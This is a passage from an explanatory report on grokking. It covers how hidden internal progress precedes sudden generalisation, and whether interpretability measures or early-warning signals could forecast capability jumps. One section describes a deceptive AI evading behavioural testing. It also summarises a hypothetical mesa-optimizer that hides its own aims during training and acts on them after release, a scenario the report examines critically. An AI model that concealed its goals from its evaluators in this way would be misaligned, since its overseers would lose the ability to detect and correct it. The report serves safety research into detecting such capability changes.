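# What grokking implies for anticipating sudden capability gains in AI systems

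## What is grokking, and why did it raise a safety worry?

Grokking happens when a neural network that has already memorised its training data later learns to generalise. The network gets every training example right early on, but keeps failing new examples for a long time. Then, with no change in the data or the training method, it starts getting those right too. Researchers at OpenAI reported the effect in January 2022, in very small networks trained on arithmetic puzzles. They took the name from "grok", a word the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for understanding something completely. People who work on AI safety took an interest because the network's answers to new questions looked no better than guesses for a long time, even though it was on its way to a full solution.

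### The basic terms

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to improve the outputs on some examples. Before training, researchers split their examples into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set (or validation set), which they hold back to check whether the network has learned anything that works on examples it didn't train on.

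Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network's top answer is correct. Loss is a continuous measure of error that depends on how much probability the network assigns to the correct answer, so it can change while accuracy stays the same.

A network can reach a perfect score on its training set by memorising or by generalising. A memorising solution is a set of weights that reproduces the training answers without any rule that works on new inputs, while a generalising solution implements such a rule. To make the difference easy to see, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a small network on 1,200 strings of thirty 1s and 0s to output whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. The other twenty-seven digits were noise. A generalising solution needs only the first three digits, whereas a memorising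 solution draws on all thirty because the noise helps tell one training string from another.

In many of these experiments, weight decay moves the network from one solution to the other. Weight decay is a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, which favours solutions that can work with smaller ones. Once the three-digit rule was in place, the weights attached to the noise digits no longer helped. Weight decay gradually removed them, and test accuracy rose sharply as the last of them disappeared.

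A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that researchers save during training so they can examine the model as it was at that moment. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation.

### The 2022 experiments

The arithmetic works like a clock's. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. The full table of such sums has 144 entries. If half of them are blanked out, a student can complete the table by noticing that the numbers wrap around, but not by just memorizing the 72 visible sums.

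In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave networks this exercise with larger tables, mostly modulo 97. They made it harder by representing each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 9 comes after 8. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but a tiny one, with two layers and about 400,000 weights.

Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as the training set. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly 1,000,000 to catch up. Loss on that half rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000 before it fell, which would have given anyone watching good reason to stop the run.

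Power and colleagues made that run deliberately extreme, switching off weight decay and extending training to a million steps to show how late generalisation can begin. In most of their other experiments they used weight decay, which more than halved the training data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives they tried. The delay before generalisation also depended heavily on the amount of data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the entries available for training, removing a further 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. For some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the entries.

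Grokking happens only within a limited range of training settings. Pearce and colleagues mapped this range by training more than a thousand models on their digit task. With too little weight decay, the models kept relying on memorised answers, and with somewhat more, they grokked. With more still, they learned the general rule without a delay, and with too much, they learned nothing. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved for a simple linear model that the choice of training settings can lengthen the delay or remove it, which adds to doubts about whether grokking matters for large systems.

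### The argument from grokking to safety

Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, drew the connection to dangerous abilities in August 2022, and labelled it highly speculative. One might hope to catch a deceptive AI system by testing it throughout training, on the assumption that it will be a bad liar before it is a good one. If abilities arrive in rapid phases, the bad-liar stage may be too short to catch. The reasoning that grew up around this worry has four premises:

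1. A network's behaviour can stay flat while its internal structure changes.
2. The behaviour can then change quickly.
3. Tests of behaviour made during the flat stretch would therefore give false reassurance.
4. Measurements of the network's internals might give warning during that same stretch.

The first premise is not obvious, because test scores would also stay flat if training changed the weights at random until it happened to find a solution, and then there would be nothing inside the model to find beforehand. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, argued against this explanation for a family of puzzles that includes the thirty-digit task, where the answer depends on whether a few hidden positions hold an odd number of 1s. Their analysis showed that training steadily amplified the right solution, though neither loss nor error rate revealed this progress.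 Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, directly measured the general circuit for modular addition and found that it formed well before test performance jumped.

In the division run, accuracy took most of the million steps to climb from chance to near-perfect. The rise looks sudden because Power and colleagues plotted the steps on a logarithmic axis, which squeezes the last nine-tenths of the run into a narrow strip on the right. The run is solid evidence of a delay, but not of a quick rise. Other set-ups have produced much sharper rises, but premise 2 is only that a quick rise can happen, so whether one does needs checking case by case.

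Premise 3 is easy to overstate. Someone who tested the division network at step 50,000 and found that it performed badly would have been right about the network at that point. The mistake would be to conclude from two or three flat results that more training won't improve them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that researchers can predict a language model's overall loss before training, but that this kind of extrapolation fails for individual abilities because they can change rapidly. They add that most of these transitions are too small to show up in the overall loss curve, so a smooth curve is no evidence that nothing has changed.

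The word "might" in premise 4 is an important qualification. Barez and colleagues accept that when a mechanism forms before the corresponding behaviour, monitoring a model's internals could reveal an ability earlier than testing would. But they also report that in nearly all demonstrations so far, researchers worked out the finished mechanism first and then went back through old checkpoints to find its beginnings.

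People have drawn opposite conclusions from these premises. Pessimists rely on the first three and conclude that abilities can appear without warning, and that clean test results are less reassuring than they seem. Optimists add the fourth and conclude that abilities leave traces before they appear, which someone with the right tools could detect. Both views depend on premise 1, but they differ on whether anyone can recognise the traces in time without already knowing what the finished mechanism looks like.

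### An early story of doom

A 2022 forum post, *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, took the pessimistic reading much further. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) describes a mesa-optimizer as an optimiser one level down from another. Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well. If the resulting network also searches for ways to reach some goal, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its goal may differ from the one its trainers intended. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans, who want many other things.

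The post describes a hypothetical system that learns from rewards and has memorised an excellent but very complicated way of behaving. In some situations, a small planning circuit could produce the same actions with less machinery. Pressure towards simplicity will cause the planner to take over in those situations whenever the memorised behaviour for them is more complex than the planner plus a description of when to use it. A better planner matches the memorised behaviour in more situations, so it controls more of what the system does.

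Up to this point, the story matches grokking, except that a planner takes the place of a rule for division. Events then move faster. The planner is far better than whatever it replaced, so it has spare capacity. It works out what training selects for and acts accordingly, although its own aims are different. The developers see a product that is very good at its job and shows no general intelligence, so they release it. The planner notices that selection has stopped and decides to try a few things.

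The author argues that stopping training before the network overfits would not provide protection. Large models may be grokking many things at once from early in training, the author suggests, drawing on a speculation by Nanda and Lieberum, and the separate jumps may combine into one smooth curve.

Grokking experiments bear on one step of this argument by showing that a compact mechanism can replace memorised answers when training favours small weights. They do not test whether that mechanism would be a planner, whether it would outperform its predecessor by a wide margin, or whether it could detect that it was under selection and hide its aims. Arithmetic tables could hardly test these things, because each cell has one right answer and the rule that fills the blanks is exactly the rule the researchers wanted. This leaves no room for a goal that agrees with the training set and diverges elsewhere.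 The case for a wide margin uses an analogy with the rapid rise of humans once they could accumulate culture, which is suggestive but concerns apes rather than neural networks.

One commenter under the post, LawrenceC, denied that grokking supplies the mechanism, because the set-ups that produce it differ materially from the training of language models. LawrenceC concluded more modestly from the experiments that simple general solutions often exist among the possible weights, but that many components have to be in place before these solutions work, and that training comes to favour them once there is enough data. That would be enough to make the first two premises plausible, but it doesn't support the part about hidden aims.

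### Three kinds of jump

Discussions of sudden gains often conflate jumps over training steps, jumps over model size and jumps between released models. For example, the abstract of a physics talk, *Grokking and emergent capabilities in deep learning*, treats grokking and emergent capabilities as the same effect, a sharp rise in performance with more data or computing power. The distinctions matter because a warning sign for one kind of jump may be useless for another.

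A jump over training steps happens within a single network, which researchers compare with its own earlier checkpoints. Because the later weights developed from the earlier ones, a mechanism can build up during training. Grokking is this kind of jump, and premises 1 and 4 apply only to this kind.

A jump over model size appears when researchers train separate networks of increasing size and plot one point for each. Researchers usually call such jumps in language models "emergent abilities". The small networks are not early stages of the large ones, so nothing accumulates from one point to the next, and any warning has to come from a trend across the series. Plots against total computing power make it harder to tell a jump over model size from a jump over training time, because a bigger model and a longer run both use more computing power.

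Sudden gains that appear as models get larger may also depend on how a task is scored. Barak's blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows smoothly with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The same can happen when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each of ten independent steps right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the success rate from about 0.1 per cent to 35 per cent, and raising it to 0.99 lifts the rate to 90 per cent. Scoring with partial credit would show steady improvement, and some researchers have concluded that emergent abilities are a mirage. Barak disagrees, arguing that many real tasks require every step to be right, and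 that nobody may know how to break a task into steps until a model has solved it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep-learning theory, allows that an abrupt curve may reflect a new mechanism, a threshold in the scoring, or both.

The public sees jumps between released models, when a new product can do something its predecessor could not. The developer may have changed the size, the data, the training method and the surrounding software all at once, and outsiders have seen none of the checkpoints in between, so an ability that grew slowly over months of training will look sudden to them. Abilities can also improve without a new model. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that researchers sometimes find simple techniques, long after the initial training, that make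 a model dramatically better at certain tasks. If the technique is only a new way of wording the request, the weights do not change, and comparing checkpoints would show no jump.

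## What was changing inside the network before the jump?

To find out what was building up while the test scores stayed flat, researchers have to know what to look for. Nanda and colleagues learned this by choosing a task simple enough that they could work out how the finished network solved it. They then measured how much of that method was already present at earlier checkpoints.

### The network and its task

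The task was addition modulo 113. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, and the network, a single-layer transformer, trained on a random 30 per cent of them, or about 3,830. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign, with each number again represented by an arbitrary symbol. It gave each of the 113 possible answers a score called a logit, with higher logits corresponding to higher probabilities.

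Nanda and colleagues used a strong weight decay of 1 and trained the network for 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here took a single training step because the network processed the whole set at every step. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent, while test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Five runs from different random starting weights all grokked.

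### Addition by rotation

The finished network adds numbers by rotation, like turning a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. At "frequency" *k*, the number *a* becomes a turn of *k* × *a* marks, and adding two numbers means making one turn after the other. A turn of 113 marks returns the dial to its starting point, so the wrap-around in modular addition needs no separate step.

For example, 50 + 70 = 120, which is 7 modulo 113. At frequency 14, 50 becomes a turn of 700 marks on a 113-mark dial, or six full circles and 22 marks. 70 becomes a turn of 980 marks, or eight full circles and 76 marks. Together the two turns end at mark 98, which is the position for 7, since 14 × 7 = 98.

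The network represents a position on the dial by the cosine and sine of its angle. With *w* = 2π*k*/113, it combines two turns using a trigonometric identity that many people meet at school:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The sine has a matching identity. The middle of the network does these multiplications. The output weights then use the results to compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for every candidate answer *c*, which equals 1 when *c* is correct and is smaller otherwise.

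A single frequency would leave very little room for error. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 112 lands one mark away from the right one and scores 0.998. The network therefore used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. These are the scores for 50 + 70 if all five count equally, which is roughly what the network does:

| Frequency | *c* = 7 (correct) | *c* = 8 | *c* = 112 |
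|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

The five waves all peak together only at the right answer. At other answers they partly cancel, so 112 gets a much lower total score than the right answer despite its near-perfect score at frequency 14.

The network learned to use trigonometry through training alone. The particular frequencies it uses seem to depend on the random starting weights. The other four runs learned the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed from run to run.

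### Checking the explanation

Wave patterns in a network's weights suggest, but don't prove, that the network relies on them. To test this, Nanda and colleagues used ablation, which means deleting or replacing part of a network and measuring how its performance changes. Their main tool was the Fourier transform, which rewrites any table of numbers as a sum of waves. It let them delete chosen frequencies from the network's output and leave the rest alone.

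The intact network had a test loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent. Replacing 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of one frequency, raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

Another test examined which combinations of neuron activity the output weights use. The explanation implies that only ten matter, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

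The improvements are the most persuasive evidence, because deleting what the explanation left out should have made the network perform worse if it had missed something important. The explanation doesn't account for every weight, since the five waves explain 95 per cent of the variation in the logits and 79 neurons don't fit the formulas well. But it is complete enough to distinguish the general method from memorised answers.

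### Two measures of hidden progress

Nanda and colleagues turned the ablations into two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly as a mechanism forms. They call the first one restricted loss, and it takes four steps to compute:

1. Take a checkpoint and record its logits for all 12,769 sums.
2. Use a Fourier transform to rewrite those logits as a combination of waves in *a* and *b*.
3. Set everything to zero except a constant and the terms that make up cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) at the five key frequencies.
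4. Calculate the loss from what remains.

Restricted loss measures how well the checkpoint would do using only the rotation method. It can fall while ordinary test loss stays high, because calculating it removes the memorised material that would otherwise outweigh the circuit's answer.

Excluded loss does the reverse. It measures the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers follow no regular wave pattern, so their contribution should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, and removing five should do little harm. The rotation circuit works entirely through those five, so a network that depends on it will start failing on the training data without them.

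This measurement uses training examples because removing the key frequencies would reveal little on test examples, which a memorising network would get wrong with or without them. Ordinary training loss cannot distinguish the memorising and generalising solutions, because both get the training examples right.

### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide the main run into three phases:

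| | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |

During memorisation, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network's improvement on the training examples didn't depend on the key frequencies.

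For the next 8,000 epochs, the ordinary loss curves barely changed. But excluded loss rose, which means the network was coming to depend on rotation for answers it had previously memorised. The sum of the squared weights fell throughout this phase, which suggests that weight decay drove the change.

The jump in test performance came in the cleanup phase, after the circuit had formed. Until then, leftover memorisation held the test score down because it still contributed to every logit, and on unseen sums that contribution was noise. When Nanda and colleagues removed the noise by keeping only the key frequencies, intermediate checkpoints became more accurate. The network had largely learned to generalise before it lost the memorisation. During cleanup, the squared weights dropped sharply, and test loss dropped with them.

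Circuit formation took up 8,000 of the 9,400 epochs before cleanup, or about 85 per cent. This strongly supports the first premise of the safety argument, that behaviour can stay flat while internal structure changes. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the flat stretch, because test loss, which normally registers partial improvement, was flat too.

The change inside the network can fairly be called continuous, but it was not perfectly steady. Restricted loss began falling early, and its curve bent at about the point where grokking began.

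Other runs support Nanda and colleagues' account of weight decay. Without weight decay, the network never grokked and excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form at all. Moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never produced grokking.

Their explanation is that memorising requires larger weights with every added example, whereas the rule requires the same weights however many examples it covers. Weight decay should therefore favour the rule once there is enough data. The results fit this explanation. Networks trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the table did not generalise within 40,000 epochs, while those trained on 60 per cent or more generalised immediately.

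### Do the phases hold up in other networks?

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler network without attention, the transformer component that moves information between positions in the input. They trained it on 75 per cent of the addition table modulo 23, with weight decay set to 2. They also found three stages driven by fitting the data and by weight decay, but the visible improvement came at a different point.

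In the network that He and colleagues studied, test loss dropped sharply during the middle stage, while the weights were still growing overall. In the last stage, from around step 10,000, weight decay slowly pushed test accuracy towards 100 per cent. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the weights shrank during the middle stage and test loss stayed flat until the end of it. The two set-ups differed in the network, the modulus, the share of data and the weight decay, so it's hard to say which of these made the difference. But the long period of flat test loss seems to depend on the set-up, even when the task is still modular addition.

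They also found that the waves start growing during memorisation, earlier than the phase names suggest. At that stage, each neuron contained a mixture of frequencies growing at different speeds, and later training pruned all but one. In a related analysis of a network trained on the whole table from small starting weights, they proved that the starting weights determine which frequency dominates each neuron. The dominant frequency is the one that starts out relatively large and has its input and output waves closely aligned.

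None of this explains why training produces waves, since the rotation method being compact doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) address this in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* by starting from the training data rather than the finished circuit. In modular addition, raising one input by 1 shifts every answer by 1. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such a shift, and Wang and colleagues show that early training therefore acts on each frequency almost separately.

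Within a single neuron, each frequency has three strengths: *u* and *v* in the weights for the two inputs, and *z* in the weights for the answer. Once the waves line up, *u* changes roughly as

d*u*/d*t* = *C* × *v* × *z* − λ*u*

where *C* is a constant and λ is the amount of weight decay. The other two strengths follow the same pattern. While all three are small, their products are tiny and growth is very slow. As they get larger, they speed each other up. Weight decay sets the bar, because a wave that doesn't take off soon enough shrinks away.

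Their experiments are consistent with this explanation. They trained on 80 per cent of the table and gave a tenth of the training examples random answers. With no weight decay, the network learned every training example, including the random ones, and scored zero on the test set. With a suitable amount of weight decay, it generalised and ignored the random answers. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were close to pure waves.

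### Hidden progress without memorisation

A few months before the paper by Nanda and colleagues appeared, Barak and colleagues introduced the idea of a progress measure. They used the puzzle about whether a few hidden positions hold an odd number of 1s. In the main experiments they supplied fresh random strings of bits at every step, so the network had no fixed training set to memorise. Memorisation therefore can't explain the flat stretch in these runs.

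The task is hard because a partly correct guess gives no sign of being close. Suppose the answer depends on three positions out of fifty. There are 19,600 possible sets of three, and a guess that gets two of the three positions right predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. Random search therefore seems like the natural explanation for a flat curve.

The experiments count against this in several ways:

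- **Early success:** Random search sometimes gets lucky and finishes almost at once. In a million runs of one set-up, no network did.
- **Starting weights:** When Barak and colleagues reran training from the same starting weights with different random examples, the networks took similar amounts of time. If success depended on chance events during training, those times should have varied much more.
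- **Network size:** A network with a thousand times as many neurons should be able to search many more places at once. Barak and colleagues tried widths of up to three million neurons, and beyond a certain point the extra neurons brought no further speed-up.

Barak and colleagues also showed that the network was instead gradually accumulating a signal from the gradient, which training computes at each step to determine how far and in which direction to adjust each weight. They found that, averaged over all possible strings, the very first gradient is already slightly different for the hidden positions. On a small sample of strings, the noise is much larger than this difference. But the difference adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while random noise grows only with the square root of that number, so the signal eventually exceeds the noise.

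From this they proved that a standard two-layer network will very probably learn the task if it starts with particular weights and trains on very large samples at each step. In their experiments, networks learned it under much looser conditions, including with one example per step, so the proof covers only part of what they observed.

A second proof explains why the curve looks so sudden. It concerns a simplified network that splits the string into equal blocks, with one hidden position in each block, and multiplies together one result per block. With three blocks, the weight *v* on each hidden position grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three start at 1, this gives

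d*v*/d*t* = *v*², so *v*(*t*) = 1/(1 − *t*)

The equation for modular addition gives the same kind of growth when weight decay is left out. The weight doubles by the halfway point, reaches 10 times its starting value after 90 per cent of the time and 100 times after 99 per cent, and tends to infinity as the remaining time runs out.

Suppose that each block has 10,000 positions. The other weights in a block stay where they started, and together they produce noise of size 100 or so. The formula for the error rate then gives about 49.97 per cent after 90 per cent of training. By that point the important weights are ten times larger than at the start, but the network is barely more accurate than a coin toss. After 99 per cent of training, the error is about 34 per cent, and it falls to zero in the last 1 per cent. Barak and colleagues proved more generally that as the blocks get longer, the share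 of training spent at 49 per cent error or worse approaches 100 per cent.

"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning: SGD Learns Parities Near the Computational Limit" tracked hidden progress in ordinary networks by measuring the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. During the flat stretch, this distance grew in a way clearly different from random drift. The same task also produced grokking when the networks were trained on a small fixed training set with weight decay.

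The flat stretch was common, but in some wide networks with an unusual type of neuron, the error fell from the start at a roughly constant rate. A hard task therefore doesn't guarantee hidden progress, which also depends on the network.

### How much hindsight the measures need

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any quantity, computed from the current state of training, that carries information about how long success will take. They admit this is a low bar. A program that tries every set of positions in a fixed order makes no discoveries along the way, but its step count is a valid progress measure. They wanted to rule out a search with no memory of its past, and finding any such measure does that, but a measure must meet a higher standard to give someone a useful warning.

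The measures for modular addition depend heavily on hindsight. Nanda and colleagues identified the five key frequencies from the finished network, so nobody could have computed their restricted loss at epoch 5,000 without first completing the run. They also tried calculating excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value, which doesn't require knowing the key frequencies and gave broadly similar curves. But an observer using this version would still need to know that the solution would be made of waves, which Nanda and colleagues learned by analyzing networks that had already grokked.

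Wang and colleagues' approach could reduce this dependence, because it derives the waves from the training data. They also applied it to a different operation, XOR, and found the frequencies it predicted. The approach predicts the form of a solution but not when the network will reach it. All five of the main runs by Nanda and colleagues finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, then went through the later phases at different times, and the researchers had no general way to predict when the jump would come. An observer could have inferred from a rising excluded loss that the network was changing its method, but not how many epochs were left before the test score rose.

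## Could the jump have been predicted in advance?

No one could have used restricted and excluded loss to predict the jump, because both measures depend on the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. They acknowledged that they had no general notion of criticality, a condition measurable during training that would show the change was imminent.

This hindsight problem applies to more than the key frequencies. Nearly everything about a network changes over a long run, as its weights grow or shrink, its gradients get smaller, and its neurons specialise. Anyone who searches a finished run for quantities that moved before the jump will therefore find some. Such findings are retrospective, whereas a forecast has to be made before anyone knows the outcome, using only what the network looks like at that point.

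Since 2023, researchers have proposed several early-warning signals that don't require knowing the solution. An early-warning signal is a quantity researchers can compute during training that should change before an ability appears. Its lead time is the number of training steps between the warning and the jump.

### Whether, when and what

A forecast about grokking can concern whether a run will grok, when it will, or which rule it will learn, and a method that predicts one of these may not predict the others. Wang and colleagues' analysis, for instance, predicts waves but not when they will occur. The proposed early-warning signals are single numbers, so at best they help predict whether and when a run will grok, and they give almost no information about which rule it will learn.

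Testing whether a method can predict grokking at all is harder than it sounds. If every run in an experiment groks, a method that always predicts grokking will be right every time. A proper test needs runs that memorise the training data and never generalise, and several of the studies have few or none.

### Signs in the first few hundred steps

The earliest proposed sign is in the training loss. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on arithmetic tables with many combinations of learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay. They measured how strongly the training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps and compared this with accuracy on held-out examples at step 10,000. The two patterns looked alike across the combinations. If that held up, an observer could use the training data alone to judge how likely a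 run was to grok after only 4 per cent of its steps. The held-out loss would have been a poor guide, since they found that it fell at first, then grew, and dropped to zero only as the network grokked.

Notsawo and colleagues measure oscillation by Hjorth activity, which they compute by summing the squared training loss over those early steps. A loss that stays high without oscillating therefore also scores high. They also compare runs with different learning rates and weight decays, which affect both the early loss and the final accuracy, so the signal may reflect the settings the observer chose. Their summary of the work gives no threshold for an alarm and no count of hits, misses and false alarms, so the correlation would need more work before anyone could use it as a forecast.

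Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for an early sign in the neurons instead. They measured synergy, which is information that a group of neurons carries jointly but that its members don't carry separately. Their measure, the O-information, is

Ω = (*n* − 2) × *H*(all) + the sum over every neuron *j* of [*H*(*j*) − *H*(all except *j*)]

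where *n* is the number of neurons and *H* is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Take two coin tosses and a third bit that records whether they differ. The three together have 2 bits of entropy, each one alone has 1, and any pair has 2, so Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. Negative values mean synergy. Three copies of a single toss give +1, which means redundancy.

Clauw and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on addition modulo 97, with five random starts for each setting. They sorted the 250 hidden neurons into ten clusters and searched every combination of clusters for the most synergistic one. Synergy peaked early in training in the networks with weight decay of 0.1 or 2, which grokked, and stayed lower in those with weight decay of 10 or 50, which didn't. Changing the scale of the starting weights produced a similar difference.

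This at least includes runs that failed. But Pearce and colleagues found that too much weight decay stops a network from learning anything, so someone could have guessed from the settings alone that the runs at 10 and 50 would fail. Clauw and colleagues report no lead times and no rule for how high a peak has to be, and they say the idea needs more models and statistical tests.

### Taking two steps in both orders

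The commutator defect measures how much the order of two training steps matters. It is documented much more fully than the early signs, because *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Yongzhong Xu, 2026) reports the results run by run.

Let θ stand for all the network's weights, and take two small batches of training examples, A and B. Each batch has a gradient, *g*_A or *g*_B, and a step of size η moves the weights by η against that gradient. A step on A followed by a step on B ends at

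θ_AB = θ − η *g*_A(θ) − η *g*_B(θ − η *g*_A(θ))

The second step uses B's gradient at the point where the first step ended. For a small η, that gradient is roughly *g*_B − η *H*_B *g*_A, where *H*_B is the table of second derivatives, which records how B's gradient changes as the weights move. Now take the steps in the other order and subtract one endpoint from the other. Everything cancels except

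θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (*H*_B *g*_A − *H*_A *g*_B)

The commutator defect is the length of this gap divided by the product of the lengths of the two steps, each taken from θ. This division cancels the η². If the loss landscape has no curvature, the gradients are the same everywhere, so the order of the steps makes no difference and the defect is zero.

Suppose a network has a single weight *x*, which starts at 0, and η is 0.1. A's gradient is *x* − 1 and B's is 3*x* − 1. Using A and then B moves *x* to 0.1 and then 0.17, while the reverse order moves it to 0.1 and then 0.19. The endpoints differ by 0.02 and each first step has length 0.1, so the defect is 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 2.

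Xu computed the defect every 100 to 500 steps, using only training examples and taking the median over five random pairs of batches. The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level.

Xu tested the alarm on two tasks other than modular arithmetic, using small transformers with at most 1.5 million weights. In SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it reads a string of brackets and outputs the number still open at each point. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm preceded the jump in 11 of them and never went off in the other, which grokked at step 2,500. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked, and the alarm preceded the jump in all 15, by between 200 and 65,000 steps.

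That is a good record of coming first. Xu goes further and fits a law to the lead times, which for SCAN is

lead = 0.149 × *t*^1.18

where *t* is the step at which the network groks. Xu reports that the law accounts for 99 per cent of the variation. Here it is beside five of the eleven runs:

| Grokking step | Alarm step | Actual lead | Lead by the law | Alarm step by the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
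| 1,700 | 800 | 900 | 970 | 730 |
| 4,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 2,650 | 1,350 |
| 16,000 | 1,500 | 14,500 | 13,600 | 2,400 |
| 27,000 | 2,000 | 25,000 | 25,200 | 1,800 |
| 115,000 | 3,000 | 112,000 | 140,000 | −25,000 |

For the slowest run, the law puts the alarm 25,000 steps before training began. Because the law's exponent is above 1, the predicted lead grows faster than the length of the run, and exceeds it for any run longer than about 39,000 steps.

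The close fit elsewhere is less impressive than it looks because the lead is calculated from the grokking step. In all eleven runs the alarm went off between steps 700 and 3,000, while the grokking step ranged from 1,700 to 115,000. The lead is the grokking step minus the alarm step, so in the slower runs it nearly equals the grokking step, and plotting one against the other is close to plotting a number against itself. An exponent above 1 is also unsurprising. If the alarm came at the same step *c* in every run, the lead would be *t* − *c*, where *t* is the grokking step, and its slope on a log-log plot would be *t*/(*t* − *c*), which is always greater than 1.

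The law has a worse problem as a forecasting tool. An observer has only the alarm step and would have to work backwards to *t*, the quantity being forecast. Under the law, an alarm at step 1,000 is consistent with grokking at about step 2,600 and also at about step 33,000. Three SCAN runs had their alarm at step 1,000, and they grokked at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500. Those runs used different learning rates, which the observer would know, but knowing the learning rate isn't enough to forecast *t*. Two runs with the same learning rate both had their alarm at step 1,500, and one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

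Xu has some evidence that the defect helps cause grokking. Random nudges that raised it made networks grok about 32 per cent sooner on SCAN and 40 per cent sooner on Dyck, but had no effect on modular arithmetic. Removing or penalising the part of each gradient that pointed away from the main directions of learning delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. This second result is weaker evidence, because removing part of the gradient could slow many kinds of learning. Even if the defect does contribute to grokking, it may not help predict when grokking will happen.

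### Watching the last hidden layer

Other signals look at the network's representation of each input, the list of numbers it computes just before choosing an answer. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, starts from the idea that a network with a general rule should represent 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 in much the same way, even if it never trained on either. ILDR stands for inter/intra-class distance ratio. Group the held-out examples by their correct answer and find the centre of each group. Then

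ILDR = (average squared distance between group centres) / (average squared distance of examples from their own centre)

The ratio is high when the groups are tight and far apart. Golwala's alarm goes off when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, a threshold chosen on one separate run and not changed afterward. On multiplication modulo 97, all eight runs grokked, and the alarm went off 500 to 1,300 steps beforehand, with an average lead of 950. In a single run on a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, the alarm went off at step 5,400 and the model grokked at step 20,200.

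The alarm's lead depended on how slowly the network grokked. In single runs, the lead was 3,400 steps with 20 per cent of the table used for training and 500 steps with 30 per cent. At 40 per cent the alarm came 500 steps late, and at 50 per cent there was no lead. Golwala attributes this to the representation and the test score improving together when data is plentiful. The procedure also made an early alarm impossible at 40 per cent, because that network grokked at step 3,000, when the baseline was measured.

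Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how many directions the representations spread over. Spectral entropy takes the share *p* of the total variation that lies along each of the *d* principal directions and computes

*H* = −(sum of *p* × ln *p*) / ln *d*

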